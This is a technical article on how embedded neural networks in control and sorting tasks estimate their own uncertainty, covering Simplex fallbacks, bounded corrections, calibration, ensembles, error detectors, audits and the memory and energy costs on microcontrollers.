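A person can't help with a decision that a machine must make thirty times a second. Many embedded networks would have to work at such speeds in closed-loop control, where a controller repeatedly measures a process, compares the result with a target and adjusts the machine. An oven thermostat works this way. *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems* (Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer, 2022) describes two ways to use a network in such a loop without relying on it for safety. Schöning and Westerkamp repeated both a year later as designs that need no human interface.

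#### A simpler controller that takes over

One design, called the Simplex architecture, pairs a network with a conventional controller and disables the network when some value crosses a limit. The conventional controller doesn't have to do the job as well as the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that it be simple, verified, and able to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety. For a vehicle, braking to a halt may be enough.

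Schöning and colleagues acknowledge that the switch is the difficult part. If it used the network's confidence, this design would share the main weakness of AI-in-the-loop inference, because a confident mistake would trigger neither a request nor a fallback. But the switch can monitor the machine instead. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) assume the network is untrustworthy and leave its uncertainty for future work.

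Nesti and colleagues built two examples, a pendulum that a motor must balance upright and a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the pendulum, they calculated a set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller is certain to recover. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the pendulum leaves that set. The rover was too complex for such a calculation, so its monitor enforces limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. The monitor and the simple controller run on the same chip as the network but in a separate software environment, so a crash or a late output from the network doesn't stop them. Nesti and colleagues report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the network in both machines. They also warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a machine unstable.

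A fallback doesn't prevent every failure. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested one for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera pictures. When a detector flags a picture on which the network is likely to fail, the fallback slows the aircraft down. With this system, the share of situations that ended in failure fell by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%, but the number of decisions per second also fell, from 33 to 25.

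Unnecessary switching is also a problem, because the machine then performs worse than it would have under the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant in which the simple controller sends the network some information so that switching happens less often. Needless fallbacks are like needless questions to an operator, except that they slow or stop the machine instead of taking up a person's time.

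#### A network with limited influence

In the other design, the conventional controller always runs the machine, and the network may only adjust its output within fixed limits. If c is the conventional controller's output, n the network's suggested correction and b the limit, the machine receives

u = c + n, with n cut off at −b and +b

Suppose an oven dries painted bolts at 200 °C. At a constant heating power of u%, its temperature settles at 20 + 3u °C, so it needs 60% power to stay at 200 °C. The conventional controller sets the power to 60% plus 2 percentage points for each degree the oven is too cold. The network may raise or lower the power by up to 5 percentage points, for instance to add heat shortly before a tray of cold bolts arrives.

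When the network suggests +3 points, the oven gets all 3. Now suppose that a broken sensor makes the network suggest −40 points continuously. The limit turns this into −5. As the oven cools, the conventional controller adds power, and the temperature settles where both effects balance. If e is the number of degrees below target, then

200 − e = 20 + 3 × (60 + 2e − 5)

which gives 7e = 15, or e = 2.1. The bolts dry at about 198 °C. Without the limit, the same fault would subtract the full 40 points, and the oven would settle 17 degrees below target.

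The developer can calculate this worst case without knowing how the network works or whether it can recognise its own mistakes. Schöning and colleagues therefore consider the design testable, whereas they think nobody can fully evaluate a network with complete control. The developer still has to test corrections that change quickly, because a network that alternates between −5 and +5 at the wrong rate can make some machines oscillate. The limit also restricts the benefit, since if a heavy tray needs 20 extra points of power, the network can supply only 5 in advance.

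Limited corrections work for quantities such as power, speed or steering angle. They don't work for the parts camera, because a category such as "bolt" can't be adjusted by 5%. The gate can fall back on sending doubtful parts to the bin for unsorted parts, but no conventional controller can take over the sorting. Schöning and colleagues make a similar point about vehicles, where only AI detects obstacles accurately enough in camera, radar and laser data. A simple fallback for such a network can slow or stop the vehicle, but a person or another system must then get it moving again.

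### The facts that would decide between them

With the operator's help, the parts camera makes 28 errors in 1,000 parts. An operator who judged all 1,000, with the network's suggestions on a screen, would have to make fewer than 28 errors to do better. Measuring the network's accuracy can't show whether people stay that careful when most of its suggestions are right.

Of the 200 parts that the camera hands over, the network would have got 158 right. An operator who got fewer right would make the system worse. The operator gets 180 right, so a larger model that gets more than that is the better choice, as long as the connection works. The comparison has to use the parts that the camera hands over, since a person or model that does well on ordinary parts may do much worse on greasy ones.

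If the 200 parts went to the unsorted bin instead, the camera would still make only 8 errors and nobody would have to answer. For washers that cost a fraction of a cent, throwing them away may be cheaper than asking. For a car in moving traffic, the choice depends on whether stopping is safe and how long the car can wait for an answer.

The more often networks make confident mistakes, the stronger the case for an operator who inspects every part, or for a limit like the one on the oven's network. Neither relies on the uncertainty score, whereas requests to a person or a larger model do.

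## Whether a network can tell when it is likely to be wrong

A network can go wrong on ambiguous parts and on novel ones, such as the coin. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from ambiguous input "aleatoric" and uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data "epistemic". Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. With a few hundred pictures of coins, the developer could add a fourth category. But if a bolt lies with its head towards the camera and looks just like a nut, more training pictures would not help the network tell them apart. A second camera at the side would help, because it would show the bolt's shank.

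### Three scores from the same probabilities

For the part in the earlier example, the network gave "bolt" 0.66, "nut" 0.24 and "washer" 0.10. The uncertainty score used so far, 1 minus the largest probability, does not depend on how the remaining probability is split between the other types.

The margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities, here 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.42. A small margin means a close call, so the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. Entropy uses all three probabilities:

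H = −(0.66 ln 0.66 + 0.24 ln 0.24 + 0.10 ln 0.10) = 0.274 + 0.343 + 0.230 = 0.847

Entropy is 0 when one type has all the probability and highest when all types are equally likely. For three types, the maximum is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Each score has its own scale and needs its own threshold. The scores can also rank pictures differently, as with these two sets of probabilities from *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026):

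| Probabilities | 1 − largest | 1 − margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The upper picture is more uncertain by the margin, because two types are nearly tied for most likely, but the lower picture is more uncertain by the other two scores. If a device may ask about only one of them, the score it uses determines which one it asks about.

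All three scores use only the final probabilities. If the network gives a coin a probability of 0.97 for "washer", all three scores are low and the coin goes into the washer bin.

### How to measure whether a score finds errors

Suppose a device sorts five parts and ranks its answers from most to least certain. Only the third and fifth answers are wrong. Each wrong answer can be paired with each right one, which makes six pairs, and in five of them the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score. The exception is the pair of the third and fourth answers, where the wrong answer ranks as more certain.

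The share of correctly ordered pairs, here 5/6 or 0.83, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A score that ranks answers at random has an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that orders every pair correctly has an AUROC of 1.

The risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible coverage. For the five parts, it looks like this:

| Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ranking |
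|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 33% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

The area under the curve is the average of the selective risks, which is 19.7% for this device. Perfect ranking would give 13% rather than zero, because a device that answers four of the five parts has to get at least one wrong. Researchers often report the difference between the two, 6.7 percentage points here, so that a network doesn't score well merely because it makes few mistakes.

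In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study the same difference at each level of coverage. The parts camera is right on 95% of parts, so with perfect ranking it could answer 80% of them without an error. It actually gets 1% of those wrong, so its gap at 80% coverage is 1 percentage point. A better score can't always close such a gap. If a bolt and a nut look identical in the picture, it's impossible to work out from the picture which one the network has mislabelled. Rabanser and Papernot also trace parts of the gap to networks too simple for the task, small test sets and distribution shift.

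A confidence score with a high AUROC can still be poor at separating right from wrong among the most confident predictions, which the device acts on without asking a person. *RAT* (2025) compares several scores on high-confidence predictions only, and every score separated right from wrong less well there than across all predictions.

### Why calibrated networks can rank errors badly

The steel network was badly calibrated, but its confidence scores separated its mistakes from its correct classifications well. Each of its two mistakes had a lower confidence than at least 256 of the 268 images it classified correctly, so its AUROC was at least 256/268, or 0.955.

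A network can also be well calibrated but unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gave every part a confidence of 95% and was right on 95% of them, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and the device would have no reason to ask about one part rather than another. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) makes the same point about predictions with a confidence of 0.7. If the network is calibrated, 30% of them are wrong, but the confidence alone doesn't show which.

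Calibration became a major concern after Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 how overconfident deep networks had become. On photographs in 100 categories, an older five-layer network had an expected calibration error of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate but had an error of 16.5%. Making a network deeper or wider increased the error, although even the smallest networks they tested had some.

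Late training may be one reason networks are overconfident. Once a network classifies almost all its training pictures correctly, training can still reduce the penalty for wrong probabilities by pushing the confidence of right answers towards 100%. In one run, this late phase made the probabilities worse on new pictures while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept training.

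Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores z by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax step:

p(bolt) = e^(z(bolt)/T) / (e^(z(bolt)/T) + e^(z(nut)/T) + e^(z(washer)/T))

With raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence in "bolt" from 0.66 to 0.50. The label stays the same, since dividing by T doesn't change which score is largest. The developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled pictures not used in training. Finding it takes a fraction of a second. Dividing by T cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

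Temperature scaling can change how pictures rank by confidence only when there are three or more categories, because the smaller probabilities then shrink or grow at different rates. At T = 0.5, which would suit an underconfident network, the two pictures in the earlier table have confidences of 0.70 and 0.75, so their order reverses.

Rabanser and Papernot trained three kinds of network on photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling improved calibration in all of them but left the gap to perfect ranking almost unchanged. A developer can still use it so that "90% confident" tells an operator the network is right about 90% of the time, but it won't help the operator find many more mistakes.

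To check whether a network's confidence score could be improved, a developer can train a second model to predict the network's mistakes, for instance from the network's internal values. If the second model predicts mistakes better than the confidence score does, the device has useful information that the score leaves out.

### Several opinions on one picture

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles get several sets of probabilities for the same picture. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal numbers to zero. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the picture through the network M times, so that every run uses a slightly different version of the network. A deep ensemble consists of M networks, each trained from different random starting weights. In both cases, the device averages the results:

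p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

It can then use the entropy of p̄ as its uncertainty score. It can also calculate how much the runs disagree, by subtracting their average entropy from the entropy of the average:

D = H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(p_M)) / M

Suppose every network in an ensemble gives the bolt with the hidden shank a probability of 0.5 for "bolt" and 0.5 for "nut". The entropy of the average is 0.69 and D is 0. For the coin, half the networks give "washer" 0.98 and "nut" 0.02, and the other half give the reverse. The average is again 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, but D is about 0.6. The high D suggests that the training data didn't determine which label the coin should get.

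The ensemble sends the coin to a person because its networks disagree, whereas any one of them alone would have sorted it. But if all of them gave "washer" 0.98, the average would also be 0.98 and D would be 0. The networks may well share the same mistakes because they were trained on the same pictures.

Running a network M times takes M times the computation, and an ensemble of M networks also takes M times the storage. That is a lot for a microcontroller. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.9 for a score that is designed for such chips and needs only one run.

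### What happens when the inputs change

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared these methods under distribution shift, using images, newsgroup messages and data on online ad clicks. They distorted two standard image collections in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Their ensembles had ten members, and their image networks with dropout ran 128 times per picture.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong distortion. On the advertising data with some entries replaced by random ones, it gave worse probabilities than no correction at all. A temperature fitted to last month's images may therefore be wrong if the lamp above the conveyor belt changes.

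Ensembles held up best overall, and five members gave most of the benefit. Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong distortion, so the advantage wasn't simply due to ten networks containing more weights than one.

Completely unfamiliar inputs were even harder. When networks trained on handwritten digits were shown pictures of letters, most methods gave high confidence, even though any digit would be a wrong answer.

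These experiments are seven years old, but later work supports their main finding. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on distorted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Selective accuracy fell further below what perfect ranking would allow as the images differed more from the training data.

### Recent measurements

On familiar images, simple scores do fairly well. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories with 92.9% accuracy. The largest probability and entropy each had an AUROC of 0.923, so the choice between them hardly mattered overall, though it can matter for a single picture.

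Gogulapati then used 1,000 labelled images to find a threshold that would, with statistical confidence, keep the selective risk at or below 5%. With entropy, the network answered 84.8% of 10,000 test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. It made about 174 errors, compared with 708 if it had answered every image. The device would have asked a person about the other 15% of the images, which included about three quarters of the network's errors. The network would have been wrong on about one in three of the images it asked about. These results come from one network, trained once and tested on images without any shift.

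In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested larger networks under 77 shifts, mostly artificial distortions but also natural photographs that are hard for networks and artistic renditions of familiar objects. For the three networks they report in most detail, the average AUROC of the largest probability was 0.854, 0.853 and 0.832. This means a random mistake had about a 15% chance of receiving a higher probability than a random correct answer. None of the 18 existing alternatives they tried raised the AUROC of any of these three networks by more than 0.0002.

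Developers can't always see the internal probabilities of a language model on a phone or laptop. Apple's interface hides them for the model of about 3 billion weights that it makes available to app developers on its devices, so Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, asked the model to state its confidence. Its average confidence on factual questions was 98.8 out of 100, although about two thirds of its answers were wrong. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.47. Three comparable open models had AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52.

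Asking the model the same question five times and measuring how well its answers agreed worked much better. The AUROC rose to 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on school arithmetic. In a test with 103 factual questions, the model answered 29 under this rule and got 24 right. Answering all of them would have produced 44 right answers and 59 errors. The rule removed 54 of those errors, but a person would have received 74 questions, including 20 that the model would have answered correctly. The method also needs five times the computation of asking once.

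### The mistakes that never trigger a request

The most serious objection to AI-in-the-loop inference is that a confident mistake never reaches the person. Gogulapati's 174 errors are examples, so even an operator who answered every question quickly and correctly would not have corrected any of them.

The operator's answers don't help the developer find the network's confident mistakes, because the device asks only about cases where it is unsure. A new network trained on those answers would learn about greasy bolts and bad angles, but not about coins mistaken for washers. The log may even look reassuring, since it records each coin as a washer with 97% confidence.

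Sometimes most of a network's confident errors are missed detections. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a compact model that looks for anomalies in computer logs. It was confident on about 98% of sessions, and only about 2% of those answers were wrong. But the confident errors included 2,105 anomalies that it classed as normal, against 84 false alarms. Missed anomalies matter most for a device that watches for rare faults. After temperature scaling, the model was still confident in roughly 1,900 of those 2,105 wrong answers.

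Raising the confidence threshold catches more errors, but the most confident errors are caught last. To catch a coin that the network classified with 0.97 confidence, the camera would also have to ask about every part with lower confidence, and it might still miss the next coin if the network classified that one with 0.99 confidence.

Shin and Kim explain why the largest probability misses such cases. Just before its final step, one of their networks represents each picture as 768 numbers. The largest probability, or confidence, is a single number computed from these. For any given picture, a small change to the 768 numbers affects the confidence most in one direction and has almost no effect in the 767 directions at right angles to it. A picture's 768 numbers can therefore be unusual while its confidence stays high.

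People who see only the answer can't easily tell when a confident model is wrong. Pandey and colleagues compared 858 right and 2,161 wrong answers that the Apple model gave with high confidence. They measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability and cautious wording. A classifier trained on these features reached an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Factory workers can spot errors more easily, because a coin in a bin of washers is easy to see if someone looks.

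Repeated runs catch confident mistakes only when the answer changes between runs. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a wrong answer and the model's high confidence in it can both persist when the input changes slightly.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

One reply is to add a detector that looks inside the network instead of at its probabilities. Gogulapati's version uses the 512 internal numbers that describe each picture. For every category, it first averages these numbers over 86 to 98 correctly classified pictures, after putting them on a common scale. For a new picture, it measures the distance to the average c of the predicted category:

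d = √( ((u₁ − c₁)² + (u₂ − c₂)² + … + (u₅₁₂ − c₅₁₂)²) / 512 )

When the network calls a coin a washer with a confidence of 0.97, its internal numbers for the coin might still be far from those for real washers. The device could then ask a person because of that distance.

In Gogulapati's test, this distance did worse than the simple scores, with an AUROC of 0.822. Adding it to a combination of confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. But every test image belonged to one of the ten categories and came from the same source as the training images, so the test covered confusion between known categories but not unfamiliar objects.

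*SECURE-AI* (2026) reports better results with distances for a cough detector. The detector sometimes mistook counting, single letters and even silence for coughs, with high confidence and low estimates of both kinds of uncertainty. The Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how widely the internal numbers vary, was large for these sounds and could flag them. The detector also missed some muffled or faint coughs, but its confidence was lower for these and their distances tended to be small. A rule based only on large distances or only on low confidence would therefore overlook one of these two kinds of error.

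The two results are consistent if a distance detector is good at finding inputs that don't resemble the predicted category but poor at separating categories that resemble each other. A developer could therefore let either score trigger a request, instead of combining them into one number as Gogulapati did. This would lead to extra requests, because unusual but correctly sorted parts would trigger the detector too.

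Shin and Kim combine the two kinds of information more carefully. They remove the main patterns in the internal numbers, which mostly repeat what the confidence already measures. They then compare what is left with training pictures of the predicted category and combine the result with the confidence, which gets most of the weight. Across 385 combinations of network and shift, the method's AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below that of confidence alone. Some older distance detectors, used alone, ranked errors worse than chance on one of the networks.

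The gain was small, though:

| Network | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

The benefit was largest where confidence alone worked worst, and larger on natural photographs than on artificial distortions. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method can't detect an input that looks typical of the wrong category even in the internal numbers. For example, an internal detector would miss a coin whose internal numbers were all typical of a washer.

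### Random checks of accepted cases

The other option is to send the operator a random sample of the parts the device was sure about. The sampling doesn't depend on any uncertainty score, so a coin accepted with a confidence of 0.97 is as likely to be picked as any other accepted part. Random audits seem untested for AI-in-the-loop inference, but the statistics are simple.

Random audits correct very few mistakes for the work they add. If the operator checks a random 80 of the 800 parts that the camera handles without asking, the operator's workload rises by 40%, from 200 parts to 280, but the sample contains on average only 0.8 of the 8 errors.

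Random checks are a good way to measure how common the mistakes are. If the operator checks 300 randomly chosen parts over several days and finds no errors, the factory can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. If the sample contains 3 errors, the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

Gogulapati uses the same kind of limit to choose a threshold before the device goes into service. The calculation covers 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of labelled images together, so each has to meet a much stricter standard. To guarantee an error rate of 5% or less, a threshold must accept at least 171 labelled images with no errors, or more if there are some errors. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold based on distance alone qualified. A factory that audits one fixed threshold needs fewer labels.

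Neither Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee nor Gogulapati's covers distribution shift. An audit can still detect a rise in errors because it samples the parts the camera is accepting now. If a new lamp raises the error rate on accepted parts from 1% to 10%, a sample of 30 will contain about 3 errors on average instead of 0.3. The operator might notice within a day, even if the camera's confidence hasn't changed. Rare, dangerous errors are harder to find by auditing. If one accepted part in 10,000 is dangerously mislabelled, the factory would have to audit about 30,000 accepted parts to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

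The operator may also have to pick up the sampled parts to judge them correctly. An audit usually finds an error after the device has acted. That may be good enough for a bin of washers, which someone can sort again, but not for a machine that can injure someone with a single wrong action. For such a machine, the developer needs protection that works when the network's confidence is high, such as the limit on the oven's network.

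## Whether uncertainty estimation and asking fit on small hardware

A score based on confidence alone requires almost no extra computation on a microcontroller, because the network has already calculated the probabilities. Dropout sampling requires several runs of the network and ensembles require several copies, so a small chip may be too slow or have too little memory for either method. Asking a person also uses energy to send the picture and wait for a reply.

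Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, measured several methods on two microcontroller boards:

| | Smaller board | Larger board |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 256 KB | 2 MB |
| Working memory | 64 KB | 512 KB |
| Clock speed | 80 MHz | 216 MHz |
| Typical power | 25 mW | 285 mW |

One of their networks recognises ten spoken words in one-second recordings. Another sorts 32-pixel-wide colour photographs into ten categories. On the smaller board, the speech network took 161 milliseconds per recording and the photograph network took 291 milliseconds per photograph.

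### Ten runs or five copies

Their measurements are enough to work out what dropout sampling with ten runs, or an ensemble of five networks, would need on the smaller board. A second copy of the speech network took up about 27 kilobytes, and a second copy of the photograph network took up about 79. The rest of each program is code that all copies can share.

| Smaller board | Speech: storage | Speech: delay | Photographs: storage | Photographs: delay |
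|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network (measured) | 85 KB | 0.16 s | 188 KB | 0.29 s |
| Ten runs with dropout (calculated) | 85 KB | 1.6 s | 188 KB | 2.9 s |
| Five-member ensemble (calculated) | 191 KB | 0.8 s | 504 KB | 1.5 s |

Five photograph networks would need about twice the smaller board's storage. In Ghanathe and Wilton's test, even two were 1.9 kilobytes too large to fit. Five speech networks would fit but would keep the chip busy 80% of the time. Ten runs with dropout take longer than the recording lasts, so a device that listens continuously would fall steadily behind. The larger board could hold five photograph networks and run them in 0.29 seconds, so ensembles are impractical only on the smallest chips.

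A developer can speed up dropout sampling by using dropout only in the last layers, since the chip then runs the earlier layers only once. But dropout sampling may not help very small networks. On handwritten digits, Ghanathe and Wilton found that dropout made a four-layer network less accurate and no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.74, against 0.75 for plain confidence). They think accuracy fell because dropout switches off parts of a network that already had little capacity. On photographs, dropout helped, raising the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.87.

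### Several output stages on one network

An early-exit ensemble needs only one run of the network. It adds output stages partway through and averages their predictions with the final one. The early stages work with partly processed data, so they need large layers to be accurate. With these layers, the photograph program grew from 344 to 736 kilobytes on the larger board, and it was 270 kilobytes too big for the smaller one. The speech version fitted, but it took 376 milliseconds, longer than running two complete networks in turn.

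QUTE uses the early stages only during training. It adds several light output stages at the end of the network and pairs each with an early stage. Before every batch of training examples, the training program copies the weights of a layer in each early stage into the matching layer of its paired final stage. This pushes the final stages to keep some of the differences among the early ones, so that they don't all make the same prediction. After training, the developer deletes the early stages and the original output stage, and the device averages the remaining stages' predictions.

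On the smaller board, QUTE added 8 kilobytes and 12 milliseconds to the speech network, and 14 kilobytes and 7 milliseconds to the photograph network. Ghanathe and Wilton tested its scores on a mixture of ordinary and distorted inputs, such as fogged pictures and noisy recordings. Compared with the confidence of the plain network, QUTE raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.87 on digits, from 0.84 to 0.86 on photographs and from 0.90 to 0.91 on speech. Given the small gain on speech, a developer of a voice-controlled switch might reasonably keep the plain network.

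The distance detectors described earlier can also run on small chips. Lamaakal and colleagues estimate that storing the averages for ten categories, using two layers of 256 numbers each, takes about 5 kilobytes, and that comparing a new input with them takes less than 2 milliseconds.

### Predicting each layer from the one before

SNAP-UQ (Lamaakal and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) checks for unusual changes from one layer of the network to the next. For familiar pictures, the numbers in one layer can be predicted fairly well from those in the layer before. An unfamiliar picture may break this pattern even when the final probabilities look normal.

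The developer chooses two or three layers to check. For each, a small projector P compresses the numbers a₀ from the layer before into a short summary z. A pair of small calculations called heads then predicts the average μ and the usual spread σ of every number in the checked layer:

z = P × a₀, and (μ, log σ²) = g(z)

The device compares the layer's d actual numbers a with this prediction:

e = [ ((a₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((a_d − μ_d)/σ_d)² ] / d

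Suppose a checked layer has only three numbers, and for the coin on the belt they are 1.0, 0.2 and 3.0. The heads predicted 1.2, 0.3 and 1.0, with spreads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The coin's numbers are off by −1, −1 and 4 spreads, so e = (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6. For familiar parts, e should be around 1.

The device adds up the errors of the checked layers, using weights w that sum to 1. If the other checked layer has an error of 2 and both weights are 0.5, the total is S = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. A logistic map turns this into a score U between 0 and 1:

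U = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S + β₂m))

In this formula, e is again 2.718, and m is a blend of 1 − confidence and 1 − margin. If the network gives the coin 0.97 for "washer", 0.02 for "nut" and 0.01 for "bolt", an equal blend gives m = 0.04. With β₀ = −4, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, the coin scores 0.52. A real washer with the same probabilities but S = 1 scores 0.05. With a threshold of 0.10, the camera asks about the coin and sorts the washer. Confidence alone could not tell them apart. Like the distance detectors, though, SNAP-UQ would miss a coin that looks typical of a washer inside the network.

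The heads learn during the network's ordinary training and need no labels, because their target is the next layer's output. The penalty they minimise rises with the error and also with log σ², so predicting a very large spread doesn't avoid the penalty for bad predictions. Fitting the β values does require labels. Lamaakal and colleagues use a small labelled set that includes distorted or unfamiliar inputs, so a developer has to collect some of these in advance.

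Each pair of heads has about 2dr + 2d weights, where r is the length of the summary z. With d = 128, r = 32 and one byte per weight, two checked layers need about 17 kilobytes. Lamaakal and colleagues estimate that the addition takes a few tens of kilobytes and typically less than 2% more operations. With the largest values they give for this estimate, d = 512 and r = 128, the heads alone would fill the smaller board's storage.

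### How far the SNAP-UQ measurements can be trusted

Lamaakal and colleagues tested SNAP-UQ on handwritten digits, spoken words and two collections of photographs, using the same two classes of microcontroller as the QUTE tests. They report that it is typically 40 to 60% smaller and 25 to 35% faster than early-exit and deep ensembles. Its AUROC was 0.90 on digits, 0.94 on speech and 0.87 on photographs in ten categories.

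The speed and size figures are hard to accept as they stand. SNAP-UQ adds calculations to a network, so it should slow the network slightly. But on the smaller board, the speech network took 113 milliseconds with SNAP-UQ and 170 without it, and the photograph network took 178 with it and 260 without. According to a note beside the results, SNAP-UQ ran in 8-bit arithmetic with some operations merged. If the plain network lacked those optimisations, much of the saving came from how the program was compiled, and SNAP-UQ's lead over the ensembles may have the same cause.

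Another problem is that the reported peak memory use for the photograph network with SNAP-UQ is 85 kilobytes, but the datasheet cited for the smaller chip lists 64 kilobytes of working memory.

The comparison of detection quality is also weak. All 42 AUROC figures for the seven rival methods match, to two decimals, those that Ghanathe and Wilton had published. However, the plain digit network was about 91% accurate in the QUTE experiments and 99% accurate in the SNAP-UQ results. The scores therefore seem to come from different networks, and it's unclear whether SNAP-UQ would still lead if someone ran every method on the same network. No other group appears to have repeated the measurements, although the code is public.

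### Consistency over time, and a lighter ensemble

When a device processes a continuous stream, sudden changes in the output can be a warning. In *TCUQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) propose a score based on a short history of results from 16 pictures or 20 sound recordings. It compares the current result with those one, two and four steps earlier, and combines changes in the probabilities, internal numbers and label with low confidence in the current result. If each entry in the history holds 32 internal numbers and 10 probabilities at one byte each, 16 entries take only 672 bytes.

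This works well for a microphone or a video camera, where one moment normally resembles the next, but badly for the parts camera, because the probabilities, the internal numbers and the label should all change when a nut follows a bolt.

TCUQ also moves its threshold as it runs, so that about a tenth of scores exceed it. This keeps the number of requests steady, but it is risky after a lasting shift. If a new lamp raises every score, the threshold rises too, and the device may go back to asking about a tenth of the parts even though it now gets half of all parts wrong.

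Tiny Deep Ensemble, which Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori proposed in 2024, saves storage by sharing almost all weights between its members. The members differ only in their normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between other layers. In a speech network with four such layers of 64 channels each, and four stored values per channel, an extra member would need only 1,024 more values.

Lamaakal and colleagues consider this ensemble method well suited to microcontrollers and say it needs little more computation than a single network, but Ghanathe and Wilton object that it needs specialised hardware. Their objection makes sense for a chip that does one calculation at a time. Once the first normalisation layers have produced different numbers for each member, the chip has to run the remaining layers separately for each one, so five members take nearly five times as long as one.

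This table compares the methods for the speech network on the smaller board. The figures in brackets are for the plain network from the same set of measurements. The last column is the AUROC for the photograph network.

| Method | Storage, KB | Delay, ms | AUROC, speech | AUROC, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 85 | 161 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Two-member ensemble | 111 (85) | 321 (161) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
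| Early-exit ensemble | 158 (85) | 376 (161) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| QUTE | 93 (85) | 173 (161) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TCUQ | 93 (85) | 169 (160) | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| SNAP-UQ | 118 (140) | 113 (170) | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Tiny Deep Ensemble | little more than one network | about one run per member | – | – |

The TCUQ row needs as much caution as the SNAP-UQ row. For the photograph network on the larger board, Lamaakal and colleagues give a delay of 59.5 milliseconds in one place and 8.9 in another. Their storage and delay figures for TCUQ almost match those already published for QUTE, which works quite differently. Some of their training results, both with and without TCUQ's own training aid, also have the same accuracy scores, error measures and standard deviations as QUTE's. Until someone repeats the experiments, QUTE's figures are more dependable, and they show a small improvement over plain confidence with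 a small overhead.

### One alarm for a lasting problem

A dirty lens affects every picture, so a single message to an engineer may be more useful than hundreds of questions to the operator. Ghanathe and Wilton tested an alarm that goes off when the average confidence of the last 100 predictions falls below a threshold. They counted an alarm as correct if accuracy on those 100 predictions was more than three standard deviations below normal.

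They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most alarms are correct and few accuracy drops go unnoticed. The score rose from 0.54 with the plain network to 0.63 with QUTE on digits, and from 0.52 to 0.61 on speech. Both versions still raise many false alarms, miss many drops, or do both to some degree. Lamaakal and colleagues also measured how soon an alarm came. In the median case, SNAP-UQ raised the alarm after 24 digits instead of 42, and after 41 recordings instead of 67. On a belt that carries one part per second, 24 parts would pass in 24 seconds.

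### The energy cost of a request

The energy that a device uses per decision is

energy = inference + score + (1 − coverage) × (sending + waiting)

Suppose the parts camera runs on the smaller board with a network as demanding as the photograph network. Each inference draws 25 milliwatts for 291 milliseconds, using 7.3 millijoules. QUTE's extra 7 milliseconds add about 0.2 millijoules. The larger board would run the same network five times faster but use 16.5 millijoules, because it draws more than eleven times the power.

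Sending the camera's greyscale image takes 1.4 millijoules at the Bluetooth figure given earlier. The energy used while waiting depends on how long the reply takes and whether the chip can sleep. The chip draws 25 milliwatts if it stays awake, but might average 0.1 milliwatts if it sleeps and wakes briefly to check for a reply. The lower figure is an assumption and depends on the radio.

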